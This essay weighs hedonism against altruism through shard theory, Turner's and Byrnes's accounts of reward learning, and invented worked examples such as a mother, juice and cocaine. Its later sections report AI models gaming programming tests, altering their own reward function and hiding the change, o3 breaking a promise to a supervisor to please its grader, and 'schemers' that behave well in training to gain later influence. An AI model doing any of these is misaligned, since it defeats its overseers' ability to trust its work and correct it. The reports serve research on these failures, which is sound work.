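Stich took another of their arguments much more seriously. In that argument, a hedonistic parent helps because she believes that helping will make her feel better, but she could learn from experience that it doesn't.

A mother whose baby cries every night at three might get up only for the relief she expects to feel when he settles. On the first night she expects relief worth 8 to her, which outweighs an effort of 3, so she gets up. He settles, but she is exhausted and feels no relief, and the same happens on the second night. If she lowers her expectation by half the shortfall each time, it falls to 4 after the first night and 2 after the second. On the third night the expected relief is less than the effort, so she stays in bed. A mother who wanted the baby to be well for his own sake would still have her reason to get up.

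Stich called the argument powerful and original but thought it needed minor changes. If the baby had kept crying, the hedonistic mother might have concluded that she had fed him when he was cold, and still believed that really helping him would bring her relief. But he agreed that a parent could lose a belief about the rewards of helping in many ways, including through misleading evidence or a bad theory, and that losing it would be disastrous for the child.

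His objection was that the mother might be unable to lose the belief. People have belief-like states that ordinary evidence barely changes. Linguists in Noam Chomsky's tradition think that speakers follow grammatical rules they cannot state, and a speaker with a completely mistaken theory of grammar still talks normally. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke think that infants' inborn assumptions about physical objects survive into adulthood, even in people who have learned physics that contradicts them. If the mother's belief that she will feel bad unless she helps her child were equally fixed, she would keep it however many nights she helped without enjoyment. She would then help as reliably as the altruist, and selection would not favor one over the other.

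Sober and Wilson noted that a hedonistic parent's desire would last only if she were "trapped by an unalterable illusion". Stich answered that natural selection might produce just such useful illusions. He claimed only that the argument had not ruled out that parents are hedonists, not that they are.

The fixed belief would also help a hedonist explain why someone might refuse the bargain. When the woman is offered the forgetting drug, she should stop expecting lasting guilt. If she can't stop, because "I will feel bad if I let someone suffer" is fixed in her mind, she will refuse for the sake of her own feelings even though she accepts that the drug works. Her refusal would then look exactly like an altruist's. The problem for the hedonist is that the woman is now acting on a forecast she knows to be false, which is very different from the original picture of a person sensibly pursuing her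 own pleasure.

Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and "Internal Reward" Explanations*, had already used one of Sober and Wilson's own arguments against them. They held that experiments on helping could not prove altruism, because a critic can always invent an internal reward, such as a warm feeling, that the helper was after. Brunero argued that if this is a problem for the experiments, it is also a problem for the evolutionary case. Sober and Wilson have a partial answer. They were comparing how well different designs would work, so the critic must also describe a mind that would reliably pursue the invented reward. Stich's fixed belief meets that requirement, at least in outline.

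Ten years after Stich's objection, Garson still found the reliability argument convincing against inferential hedonism, which depends on beliefs about what will bring pleasure. He continued to accept reinforcement hedonism. The mother's sleepless nights do not refute that view, because the thought of a healthy baby may still please her. If reinforcement hedonism is true, her concern for the baby should eventually fade if even that thought stops bringing her pleasure or relief. Parents who went on caring in such a state would therefore be good evidence against the view.

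Garson also agreed with Sober and Wilson that hedonism should not be treated as the default view. If an argument for altruism fails, it therefore does not follow that hedonism is true.

### From children to strangers

In her *Review of Unto Others*, Susan Blackmore regretted that Sober and Wilson had used parental care as their main example, since it seems the least peculiar kind of human caring and the easiest for evolutionary theory to explain. One mother who wants her baby's welfare for its own sake is enough to refute the claim that all ultimate desires are for pleasure. But the choice of example matters a great deal for the bargain, because the victim need not be the chooser's own child. A woman whom selection had equipped to care directly about her own children would presumably refuse the bargain if one of them were the victim, but she might still accept it at a stranger's expense.

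Concern for strangers could have been learned. Stich describes a theory by the philosopher Chandra Sripada, who argues that people do better when they follow their neighbours' rules, whatever those are. We may therefore have evolved a mechanism that picks up local rules and makes us want to follow them for their own sake. Children would then grow up wanting to help strangers if the local rules required it, but many might not if there were no such rule. Most of the best experimental evidence for altruism comes from C. Daniel Batson's studies, and Stich points out that the participants were all Americans and nearly all college students. Even if those students care about strangers for the strangers' own sake, people elsewhere may not.

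Reward could also have taught the woman to care. Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz (2019), whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, classify desires by what a person wants and how she came to want it. Even sea slugs learn from reward, and Piccinini and Schulz think this ancient mechanism evolved because it benefits the animal that learns. So if a person wants others to be well because she has been rewarded for wanting it, they regard her desire as selfish in origin. They still count it as altruism, of a "non-classical" kind, because she wants the other person to be well.

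## The view that reward shapes values without becoming what people value

Piccinini and Schulz accept that reward can teach a person to want other people to be well. In 2022 Turner and Quintin Pope, then a doctoral student in computer science, proposed a way this might happen and called it shard theory. A shard is an influence on a person's decisions that past rewards have built up and that particular situations activate. The same woman might have one shard concerned with juice, one with an old friend and one with keeping promises. When several are active, they compete to influence her decision. Reward explains how the shards formed, but none of them has to be concerned with reward itself.

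### How a liking for juice develops

Take the child who discovered apple juice.

1. She sees the carton on the table and thinks something like "that's what Dad was drinking".
2. She reaches for it and drinks, and the sweetness sets off a reward signal.
3. Credit assignment, the process that decides which earlier thoughts or actions a reward strengthens, picks out what came just before: recognising the carton, reaching, tilting it.
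4. Those thoughts and movements become more likely in similar situations, so the next time she is thirsty in the kitchen she looks for the carton.
5. Over the years she learns to ask for juice, to notice when it is running out and to buy some on the way home. Each success strengthens whatever she was thinking at the time.

All these thoughts are about juice and how to get it. She had never heard of her reward signal and wasn't thinking about it, so the reward could not strengthen any thought about it. Turner gives a contrasting case in *Reward is not the optimization target*. If someone goes for pizza while thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", credit assignment will strengthen that thought too, making them a little more like a person who cares about reward for its own sake.

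Turner anticipates the objection that a learner would come to think about reward early on, since all its successes have reward in common. He imagines an agent that puts away rubbish in a blue room. Its successes also have blue walls in common, yet nobody expects it to end up valuing blue walls. The comparison is not quite fair, because moving the agent to a green room would soon separate blue walls from reward, while its successes would have reward in common in any room. Turner also needs, and makes, the claim that a learner builds mostly on thoughts it already has.

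Now suppose a surgeon offers the grown woman a wire in her brain and a button that sets off her reward signal directly. She knows roughly how habits form, so she can predict that each press would strengthen whatever led her to press, and that after a few weeks she would want little else. The juice would go sour in the fridge and she would stop answering her friends' calls. Given what she cares about now, she finds that future dreadful. Turner thinks people usually do not wirehead for this reason: they have learned to care about things like dogs, so they do not want to become someone who wants little besides the button.

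In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Pope adds the qualification that people don't object to every change in what they are good at or inclined to do. A programmer would happily take a pill that made her better at one programming language than at the one she now prefers, but not one that made her a worse person. He thinks we call some of our preferences values partly because other people encourage them and partly because we approve of them when we reflect. If so, the woman's objection to the wire may depend on what she would lose, and she might accept a wire that ended only her interest in juice.

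### From juice to a friend, and from a friend to a stranger

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was working, uses friendship as its example. When a person sees a friend smile, this triggers a reward signal. Credit assignment then strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to meet the friend or tell a joke. After this happens many times, the person has a shard that steers her towards the friend's company whenever she thinks of the friend.

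If someone then offered her the bargain with this friend as the victim, she would picture the friend in pain, and everything she had learned about him or her would count against accepting. She could refuse without expecting to feel guilty. So the forgetting drug should make no difference, because the friend would suffer whether or not she remembered the bargain. The tranquilliser should make no difference either.

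It is less clear why she would have learned to care about how the friend feels. The reward came when the friend was smiling, the friend was happy and she herself felt good. If she had learned to care about smiles, she would be content with a friend who suffered while smiling, and most adults would not be. Perhaps a child who attends only to smiles is often wrong about how an afternoon is going, so thoughts about the friend's feelings lead to reward more reliably. But thoughts about her own pleasure might be more reliable still. Turner can reply that a child playing with a friend is mostly thinking about the friend, which seems true of some children and some games.

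Concern for strangers is harder for shard theory to explain. The woman has never seen the lost soul smile and will never meet it, so her concern for it would have to carry over from what she learned with her friends. Learning often carries over to similar cases. Turner suggests that someone who already runs away from wolves can learn from one frightening bear to run away from large furry animals in general. But shard theory doesn't specify how far concern for a friend should spread, and it seems compatible with the woman refusing the bargain if a friend would suffer but accepting it if the victim were a stranger.

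Turner and Pope's account is close to Garson's reinforcement hedonism, but it gives the reward signal the role that Garson gives pleasure, and a reward signal need not feel like anything. Both views suggest that concern for a friend should weaken if acting on it stops bringing reward, just as the child would lose interest in a carton that was always empty.

### A drug on the other side of the world

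Some learning methods come with a mathematical proof that they end up with the best possible behaviour for a given reward function. Turner argues that if people learned by such a method, it could force them to become drug addicts. His example is value iteration, a method that keeps a table with a value for every situation. It goes through the whole table again and again, replacing each value by

V(s) ← the largest, over all available actions, of r + γV(s′).

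As before, r is the reward and s′ the next situation.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a drug bringing a reward of 1,000 lies twenty steps from the woman's home. Travelling brings nothing, and neither does anything after the drug. If she stays at home she gets 5 at every step for ever. Let γ be 0.9, and let every value in the table start at 0. After one pass through the table, the place where the drug is has a value of 1,000. After two passes, the place one step away from it has a value of 900, and after three, the place two steps away has 810. The drug's value spreads backwards one step at a time until, on the twenty-first pass, it reaches her home, where it is worth

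1,000 × 0.9²⁰ ≈ 122.

Staying at home forever is worth 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50, so she sets off. She would still set off if the drug were 28 steps away, where it would be worth about 52, but not at 29 steps, where it would be worth about 47.

She has never tried the drug, and value iteration does not require her to, because the method starts with complete knowledge of where every action leads and how much reward it brings. A learner without that knowledge has to find out by acting. Lecture slides from MIT describe the usual approach, in which the learner tries an action in some situation, observes what happens, and adjusts its estimate for that action in that situation.

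Suppose the woman learns this way and always stays at home. Her estimate for staying climbs towards 50. Her estimate for setting off starts at 0 and is still 0 after ten thousand steps, because she never sets off and so never discovers the drug. The proofs that such a learner finds the best behaviour assume that it keeps trying every action in every situation. Turner points out that anything in the real world that tried every action even once would quickly kill itself, so he thinks the proofs do not apply to people or to capable machines.

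### What an untried action contributes

Turner's essay mainly concerns methods called policy gradients. A policy is a rule that gives each available action a probability, and these methods adjust the policy directly after seeing how much reward followed. The basic update is

θ ← θ + αG ∇ log π(a | s).

In this formula, θ stands for the policy's adjustable settings, and π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in situation s. G is the reward that followed, α is the speed of learning, and ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction in which to change the settings to make action a more likely. Here a is always an action the learner took, so an action it did not take has no G, however large the reward would have been.

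Suppose that on a free evening the woman sees a friend with probability 0.99 and takes cocaine with probability 0.01. Each option has a score, and a higher score makes that option more likely. Let α be 0.1. She sees her friend and receives a reward of 5. Under the standard version of the rule, the friend's score rises by 0.1 × 5 × 0.01 = 0.005 and cocaine's score falls by the same amount. The probability of cocaine drops from 1 per cent to about 0.99 per cent, although she has learned nothing about cocaine. If she had taken it and received 1,000, its score would have risen by 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.99 = 99, and from then on she would almost never have done anything else.

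The argument works only for someone who is already extremely unlikely to try cocaine, but the update rule does not explain why she is. If her chance of trying it were 1 per cent each evening, she would probably do so within a few months. If it were one in a million, the risk over sixty years of evenings would be only about 2 per cent. Something else has to explain such a low chance, such as what her parents told her or what she has read about addiction. Turner himself recommends keeping cocaine out of the crib until children can understand the consequences.

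Reward can also indirectly affect someone's willingness to do something they have never tried. Someone who has learned to enjoy getting drunk at parties may be more willing to accept cocaine at one, because the two situations are similar.

### People can value things they have never tried

The woman has never tried cocaine but expects it to feel wonderful, and someone who plans can act on such a belief. Seth Herd, who has studied dopamine's role in human decisions, raised this objection on the forum LessWrong in an answer to the question *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024). He argued that people are model-based learners at least some of the time, particularly when a decision is important, so Turner's claim does not apply to them.

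Turner had largely conceded the point about algorithms in September 2023, when he added a note limiting the essay to "the model-free policy gradient setting". He had originally written that he had looked at a few model-based designs and thought the key lessons carried over. With the essay limited in this way, the mathematics of policy gradients can't by itself show that human planners do not pursue reward.

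The ability to plan still does not determine what a person plans for. Imagine two women who both plan ahead and agree on every fact, including that cocaine would set off an enormous reward signal. One scores each plan by the reward signal she predicts, so she takes the cocaine. The other scores each plan by what she has learned to care about, such as her job, her friend and her savings, so she declines. Steven Byrnes, another AI researcher, makes a similar distinction between the reward function and the learned value function.

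Herd thinks people are more like the woman who predicts reward, except that they predict it badly. On his account, we imagine a few striking outcomes and roughly average the rewards we expect from them. The suffering of someone we love is vivid and can outweigh a great deal of pleasure, so a person may refuse bliss without having added up the rewards properly. He expects more rational and capable people to follow expected reward more closely.

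The disagreement could be tested. If Herd is right, people who are good at such calculations and have plenty of time to think should accept the bargain more often than others. On Turner's view there is no particular reason to expect this, because careful thought might equally make the victim seem more real. Intelligent people who still refuse after long reflection would be some evidence against Herd's view, though he could say that even they calculate imperfectly.

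Some planning programs do seem to pursue reward. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and similar games, searches for the moves most likely to lead to a win, which is what it is rewarded for. Even a policy-gradient method can produce a network that responds to reward. Suppose programmers train a neural network on a machine with two levers, only one of which gives a reward, and occasionally swap the levers. Without a record of its past results, the network will learn to pull the left lever and will keep pulling it after a swap, but with that record it can learn to switch after perhaps five failures, even if the programmers have stopped adjusting its settings.

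The game contains no task apart from getting reward, so it is hard to tell whether the second network counts as a reward optimizer in Turner's sense. The lever example resembles a person changing cafés when the coffee gets worse. She responds quickly to reward, but she might do so because she wants good coffee.

### How much weight pleasure has

In the pizza example, Turner expects most people to take the pleasure without the pizza. He says this would make no sense if people simply steered towards futures where they had eaten pizza. He also thinks that some people care strongly about reward for its own sake, and that intelligent learners in general will have some weaker values about it. But he denies that reward will be their main motive.

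This concession doesn't make most people reward optimizers by his definition, since a reward optimizer has to reliably choose reward without the task. A woman who would take the pleasure of pizza without the pizza, and the pleasure of a film without the film, but who refuses to let someone suffer for her happiness, is not a reward optimizer. But the concession makes the theory harder to test. If people have some concern for their own pleasure and some for other people, the theory is compatible with both refusing and accepting. To test it, Turner and Pope would have to predict who will refuse.

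The view does provide a basis for such a prediction. If rewards strengthen whatever thoughts came before them, people who habitually think about how good things will feel should come to care more about pleasure than people who think about the things themselves do. A person who chooses a restaurant for the pleasure of eating should be more tempted by the bargain than one who chooses it to see her friends, even if both enjoy the meal equally.

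In the interview, Pope describes another way values affect choices. He distinguishes the plans that come to mind from the preferences a person uses to compare them. Asked how to get someone's mother out of a burning building, people think of firefighters carrying her out, not of an explosion that throws her body clear, although that would also get her out. On most evenings the woman probably never considers cocaine, so she has nothing to refuse. Her friend's offer makes her consider it, and the bargain is also an explicit proposal. We can therefore learn from her refusals of explicit offers how she compares options, but we may miss most of the ways her values keep her away from drugs.

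### The objection from heritability

Shard theory gives a large role to learning within one lifetime. Pope accepts that genes determine how the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is organised at birth, but he thinks this starting structure contains little information about behaviour. He told Filan, the interviewer, that reward signals and error correction are basically the main driver of human learning.

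Critics from behaviour genetics object that people's values are partly heritable. Studies of twins, and more recently of DNA, attribute some of the differences in people's attitudes and biases to their genes. The critics ask why genes should matter so much if values grow out of each person's own history of rewards.

A defender can answer that a trait may be heritable even if none of its details are inborn. Mathematical ability is probably heritable, but nobody is born knowing algebra. Genes may affect how fast someone learns, how her brain is initially wired, or how strongly particular events reward her. Suppose a sip of juice brings one sister a reward of 10 and the other a reward of 4. They learn by the same rule and drink the same juice, but the value of juice settles at 10 for one and 4 for the other. A twin study would find that liking juice is heritable, even though both sisters learned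 to like it.

The same could be true of sympathy. If a girl's brain responds more strongly to a friend's smile, she may grow up kinder, and her identical twin would too. Heritability therefore limits what shard theory explains but does not refute it. Much of the difference between a person who refuses the bargain and one who accepts it may come from which events rewarded them, and Turner and Pope have no list of those events. The critics also want to know why some people become addicted to fentanyl while others in the same town do not. A theory that explained only why people resist direct reward would leave out the many who give in.

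### Cheating by AI systems

Turner's essay is mainly about AI systems, and researchers can test its claims on those systems in ways that would be impossible with people. The researchers know exactly what they rewarded and can compare copies of the same system at different stages of training.

By 2025 AI models were often cheating on programming tasks, for example by writing code that returned the exact answers the tests expected without solving the problem. Researchers call this reward hacking, and some readers asked Turner whether it proved him wrong. In December 2025 he replied that the term covers two different things. In specification gaming, a system finds an unintended solution that earns a high score, much as a student might memorise last year's exam answers. In reward optimization, the system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by rewriting the program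 that calculates it. This is closer to a student breaking into the school office to change her mark. Turner thought that the cheating in AI models was almost entirely specification gaming.

Turner cited an experiment in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models on increasingly serious misbehaviour, from flattering users to altering a checklist to hide an unfinished task. The models then occasionally altered their own reward function, and sometimes a file that would have revealed the change, although nobody had trained them to tamper with their rewards. Anthropic emphasised that this happened at all, while Turner emphasised that it happened in only 8 of 33,000 trials, by his count. A reward optimizer in his sense should have taken the opportunity nearly every time, so these models were not reward optimizers, though they may have been learning to become them.

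He also warned against reading too much into what models write while they reason. A model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well. It may be imitating the many texts in which AI systems talk that way, or it may want reward as a means to something else. The model contradicts his original claim only if it wants reward for its own sake.

Turner withdrew one of his arguments. In 2022 he had reasoned that a learner would form its main values before it had any idea of reward, and that by the time it understood reward, it would resist changing those values. But language models learn from enormous amounts of text before anyone rewards them, so they already have the concept of reward and have read stories about AI systems that pursue it. Turner now thinks reward optimization is more likely than he did in 2022, but he still predicts that ordinary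 training will not produce it spontaneously.

### Whose approval a model follows

A model that wants to do what its developers intend behaves the same way as one that wants a good mark from its grader, the automated process that scores its work, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, distinguished between the two by changing what models believed about the grader. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, did the work with the developer OpenAI. The researchers could not just tell the models what the grader rewarded because, as OpenAI explains, models can be suspicious of claims in their instructions.

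The researchers took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented news articles, memos and textbook passages. In the documents for one copy, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The documents for the other copy reverse the two preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

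The main subject was o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, at intermediate stages of capabilities training and without any safety training. Earlier in this training, the copy that believed the grader rewarded finishing the task broke its promise 40 per cent of the time, and the copy that believed the grader rewarded honesty broke it 24 per cent of the time. Late in training the figures were 87 and 9 per cent, so the gap had grown from 16 percentage points to 78.

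The researchers found a similar trend in morally unimportant choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 programming evaluations, o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users or the company's leadership. When the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other, its choices changed much less. Højmark and colleagues had also checked the method on three models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, users or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified the authority each model was trained to please.

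Training a model to cheat also had a large effect. For gpt-oss-120b, another OpenAI model, the average shift in the grader's favour was 33 percentage points in the ordinary version and 86 in a version trained to game its tests. Turner is right that specification gaming and reward-seeking are different, but this result suggests that training a model in the first can encourage the second.

These results are the best evidence so far that reward training can make a system care about whatever hands out the reward, but they don't refute Turner's claim as he defined it. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking to the degree that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, which is a broader definition than his. When a model breaks a promise in order to finish a task, it both completes the task and gets the grader's approval, so the choice doesn't show which of the two it was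 pursuing.

The reverse condition comes closer to showing a preference for reward. In it, the late version of o3 could either finish the task, as the leadership wanted, or keep its promise, as the grader wanted. It kept the promise 91 per cent of the time, apparently choosing reward over the task. But a model might keep promises for other reasons, and the researchers suspect that documents about honesty made both copies more honest. Their method also can't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that wants it to avoid being changed. In December 2025 Turner had said he would count a system as evidence against his view only if it also tried to influence the reward signal itself, and the promise experiment did not test that.

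### Different motives with the same training record

Reward may not determine which motive a learner acquires. In December 2025 researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, published the "behavioral selection model". The model predicts a system's motives by considering which patterns of thought would cause it to behave in ways that preserve those patterns through training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later note, describes three possible results of training. A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something close to it, for its own sake. A schemer has some long-term goal and behaves well in training to gain influence later. A kludge is a collection of narrower motives that happened to earn reward, such as flattering users or making tests pass.

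All three can behave identically throughout training and differ sharply afterwards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, published in January 2026, treats reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because reward is a simple goal and pursuing it takes no unnecessary reasoning. The same reasons also support other motives close to reward, such as wanting to be the version that training selects.

Turner had used a similar observation to support his own view. If an agent receives reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects equally strongly for reaching the goal, reaching red objects and seeking reward. He also noted that evolution selected people for leaving descendants without making that their overriding aim. His argument is weaker when the grader makes mistakes. If a flawed test accepts bad code, a system that thinks about the test will score higher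 than one that thinks only about writing good code, so training will favour it. The trend in o3 is what one would expect if this were happening.

Parents are imperfect graders too. If a girl's parents praise her for being kind to her brother but notice only half of what she does, she could learn to care about him or to be kind only when someone is watching. In the second case, we should expect her to accept a bargain that nobody will ever find out about. A woman who refuses it even with the forgetting drug probably learned something other than how to earn approval.

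The note on behavioral selection also acknowledges that it leaves out the effects of reflection, which may matter more than anything else, and of culture, which explains a great deal of human motivation. A woman may refuse the bargain because she read *The Brothers Karamazov* and thought about it for years, and a simple record of what had earned her reward would not predict that.

Turner changed his mind because language models read about reward before they receive any. Children care about their friends and toys long before they hear of a reward system in the brain, so his old argument may still work for people, at least if reward means the signal. It works less well if reward means pleasure, because even a small child who may not know about dopamine knows that some things are fun. Her rewards could strengthen that thought from the beginning, which may be why Turner expects most people to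 choose the pleasure over the pizza.

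## The view that reinforcement learning predicts the refusals

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, shares Turner's view that people do not mainly aim at their reward signal. He also thinks that the brain is a reinforcement learner, and that we should expect such a learner to turn down cocaine. On his account, step 1 of the argument is wrong because the learner takes the option that seems better when it thinks about it, not the one it believes will bring more reward. How good an option seems depends on earlier rewards and on any rewards that the thinking itself triggers.

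Byrnes relies more on inborn drives than shard theory does. He believes evolution built concern for other people's feelings into the human reward function. He expects that a learner whose reward function lacked this concern would treat people with the indifference of a sociopath, however much it knew about them.

### Two scores for the same drug

Byrnes discusses addictive drugs in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), an essay criticising a proposal for future AI systems by the computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton. He describes people as learners who think of plans and score each one with a value function before acting. The reward function responds to a drug only after the person has taken it, and its signal then corrects the value function. The woman has not tried cocaine, so her value function can still give the plan of taking it a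 low score, even though her reward function would give the drug a high one. Her decision depends on the value function.

Suppose, with invented figures, that taking cocaine has a value of −5 for her and going home has a value of 0, so she goes home. If she took it anyway and received a reward of 100, with nothing afterwards, the prediction error would be

δ = 100 + 0.9 × 0 − (−5) = 105.

With α at 0.5, the value of taking cocaine would rise from −5 to 47.5, and she would accept the next offer.

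Byrnes has never taken cocaine. He is confident that it would give him very intense feelings, but imagining it hardly moves him. He concludes that credit assignment responds strongly to a person's own experience and very little to hearsay or neuroscience papers. For example, people don't become addicted to cocaine by reading about it. A score near zero would be enough to make the woman prefer an evening with a friend. The plan would probably score well below zero only if it reminded her of something she already dislikes, such as losing her job.

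This explanation works only while her value function is wrong about the reward. The update rule tends to remove such errors, and a learner that had tried everything often enough would score cocaine as highly as the reward function does. Byrnes accepts this and compares wireheading to an addictive drug, since anyone who tries it will want to repeat it. His prediction therefore applies to people who have not tried the drug. Turner made a similar point about untried actions, but his mathematics covered only learners that do not plan. Byrnes extends the point to learners that plan.

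Some people also take medication that changes how a drug will affect them. Disulfiram makes people ill if they drink alcohol, and naltrexone blocks the effects of opioids. Byrnes describes taking them as, in effect, editing one's own reward function to agree with one's value function. These cases are harder for him to explain than the untried drug. Someone who has drunk heavily for ten years has received thousands of rewards from alcohol, so her value function should have learned to score drinking highly. Something else must explain why she takes disulfiram. A patient maximiser of the discounted sum of rewards might take it too, so the example does not favour Byrnes's theory over the one he rejects.

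### Rewards that depend on thoughts

Most reinforcement learning programs receive reward for outward events, such as winning a chess game or keeping a pole balanced. In *The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of an online series that he last revised in January 2026, Byrnes calls these rewards "behaviorist" because they depend only on what an observer could see. Other rewards depend on what the learner is thinking, and his example is curiosity. Two pupils may stare at the same page, but only the one who suddenly understands it gets the reward. Byrnes points out that the standard mathematical descriptions of reinforcement learning do not allow for the second kind.

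The difference matters for the bargain because a reward function that depends on the woman's thoughts can respond to the victim while she is deciding whether to sign. If it depended only on outward events, it could not respond until news of the suffering reached her, which might never happen in a happy life far away from the victim.

*Social drives 1* (2025) suggests why evolution might have produced rewards like this. Genes can build a detector for the sight of a big spider, but a big spider hidden behind the sofa is also a threat. If a person were punished only when she saw a spider, she could feel better by closing her eyes, and she would gradually learn not to worry about unseen spiders. Byrnes proposes that part of the brain learns which thoughts go with seeing a spider and feeds its prediction into the reward function. The thought of the spider behind the sofa is similar enough to those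 thoughts to trigger real negative reward, so she keeps avoiding the sofa.

He thinks that concern for other people works the same way. He uses "sympathy reward" to mean reward, positive or negative, triggered by the thought of how another person feels. It occurs when a friend in the room is visibly happy or in pain, and also when the friend is abroad and one only believes she is suffering.

Understanding someone's feelings is not enough to produce this reward. Byrnes imagines a person with no social drives who sees a man, Ahmed, queueing for ice cream. She learns what Ahmed wants and how to get ice cream, but she will join the queue only if she wants some herself. Hunters can also think about what an animal wants while trying to kill it. The woman offered the bargain could know exactly how much the victim would suffer and not mind.

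Sympathy reward also helps explain concern for strangers, which is difficult to explain with shard theory. A habit of concern learned with friends should fade once it stops bringing reward, but on Byrnes's account the thought of a suffering stranger can keep triggering negative reward, so the concern can last. He also thinks we feel less sympathy for people who seem unimportant to us, and that an enemy's suffering feels good. If so, the woman should refuse the bargain more readily when the victim is her sister than when it is a stranger, and she might gladly accept it if she hated the victim.

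### Approval reward

Byrnes calls a related signal approval reward. It occurs when someone else seems to feel good or bad about oneself. *Social drives 2* (2025) attributes several motives to it, including the wish for credit, the fear of blame and the desire to live by the standards of people one likes or admires. He thinks imagined approval produces a weaker version of the same reward. In his view, most people briefly imagine how they look to others perhaps 10,000 times a day, often without noticing, and the feeling they get when the picture is flattering is sometimes called pride.

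The philosophical paper *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that from early in human history, approval and disapproval worked as reinforcement and punishment and helped to pass on norms. Byrnes adds that the imagined approval of absent people can also be a reward.

This addition explains why approval reward might produce more than a wish to be seen behaving well. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) describes a programmer who secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices her robot following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want her to notice. A person whose reward depends on her own thoughts can receive it alone by imagining what her friends would think. If he is right, a girl whose parents notice only half of her good deeds may still grow up to refuse a secret bargain.

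Byrnes also uses approval reward to explain long-term plans. An eighteen-year-old who takes a chemistry class to become a doctor has never been a doctor, so no past reward from practising medicine can be motivating her. Someone saving for a car has to go without things for three months. Byrnes thinks both are usually rewarded now, by pride in the plan and by telling friends about it or imagining telling them.

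The drinker at breakfast may be in a similar position. Byrnes thinks that people's preferences about their own desires come mostly from approval reward. A drink may still seem very attractive to her, while she finds it painful to picture herself as a drinker and pleasant to picture herself sober. She takes the tablet when those pictures are foremost in her mind. This suggests that people whose friends admire heavy drinking would be less willing to take disulfiram, even if drinking harms them just as much.

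### Three people consider the bargain

In an invented example, Ana, Beth and Clara receive the same offer of lasting happiness at someone else's expense. They agree on all the facts, including how much reward each option would bring.

| | Score for accepting | Score for refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, who adds up her predicted future reward | 100 | 10 | accepts |
| Beth, who scores the plans as she thinks about them now | 40 − 70 = −30 | 10 | refuses |
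| Clara, who does the same but has no sympathy reward | 40 | 10 | accepts |

Beth could correctly predict a future reward of 100 and still refuse. Imagining the happy years is less powerful than living them, so the thought of them brings only 40, while the thought of the victim brings −70. She chooses by how these thoughts affect her, not by the reward she predicts.

Clara also judges the plans by how they seem to her now, and she accepts. So judging plans this way explains Beth's refusal only if something in the plan also seems bad enough to her. With these figures, the thought of the victim has to lower her evaluation of the plan by more than 30.

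Beth resembles the hedonist's woman who chooses the plan that is most pleasant to contemplate. Neither the forgetting drug nor twice the promised happiness would probably change Beth's mind. But her scores are estimates and signals in a learning system, which may or may not be the same as pleasure. Byrnes himself hesitates to equate wanting to feel good with wanting a high reward signal.

### Agents that judge by their present reward function

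Computer scientists had already studied the difference between Ana and Beth in artificial agents. Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) contrasted agents that maximise the reward they will receive with agents that apply a given utility function to the events they foresee. Byrnes thinks the brain is closer to the second design.

The two designs come apart if an action would change the reward function. Let R₀ be the reward function the agent has when it decides, and let R₁, R₂ and so on be the functions it will have later. An agent like Ana calculates

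R₁(s₁) + γR₂(s₂) + γ²R₃(s₃) + …

for each plan, where s₁, s₂ and so on are the situations to which the plan leads. An agent that judges by its present reward function calculates

R₀(s₁) + γR₀(s₂) + γ²R₀(s₃) + …

Suppose a surgeon offers Ana a wire that will make every later day register as a reward of 100, although she will spend those days in a chair. By her present reward function, an ordinary day is worth 10 and a day in the chair is worth 0. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the rewards she will register sum to 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 with the wire and 100 without it, so Ana accepts. An agent that judges the same days by its present reward function gets a sum of 0 with the wire and 100 without it, so it declines.

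*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), by Tom Everitt, Daniel Filan and colleagues, shows when this protection holds. An agent's ability to modify itself is harmless only if the agent judges the future by its current utility function and anticipates the consequences of modifying itself. Someone who asked for the wire to relieve her back pain, and assumed she would otherwise live as before, could end up in the chair by accident.

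Even an agent that meets both conditions may accept some shortcuts. In later work, Everitt and others distinguished changing the reward function from feeding it false information. If R₀ scores what a person sees, a convincing film of her friends may score as highly as their company. If R₀ scores pleasure, she may eagerly accept the wire because it provides what she already values. An agent that judges by its present reward function protects whatever it now cares about, even if that is only its own pleasure.

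Byrnes thinks the reward function a person already has would score cocaine highly, so one of these agents, judging by that function, might take it. His learner declines because its value function does not yet reflect that score. After one dose the value function changes, as it did when −5 became 47.5, but R₀ in the formula stays the same however often the agent tries the drug.

### The 2025 exchange

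A reader commenting on Byrnes's essay about Silver and Sutton asked about a mathematician who turns down a drug that would make him feel he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. Byrnes replied that the human reward function does not reward proving theorems as such. He guessed that it rewards satisfying curiosity and being admired, and that a proof would bring both.

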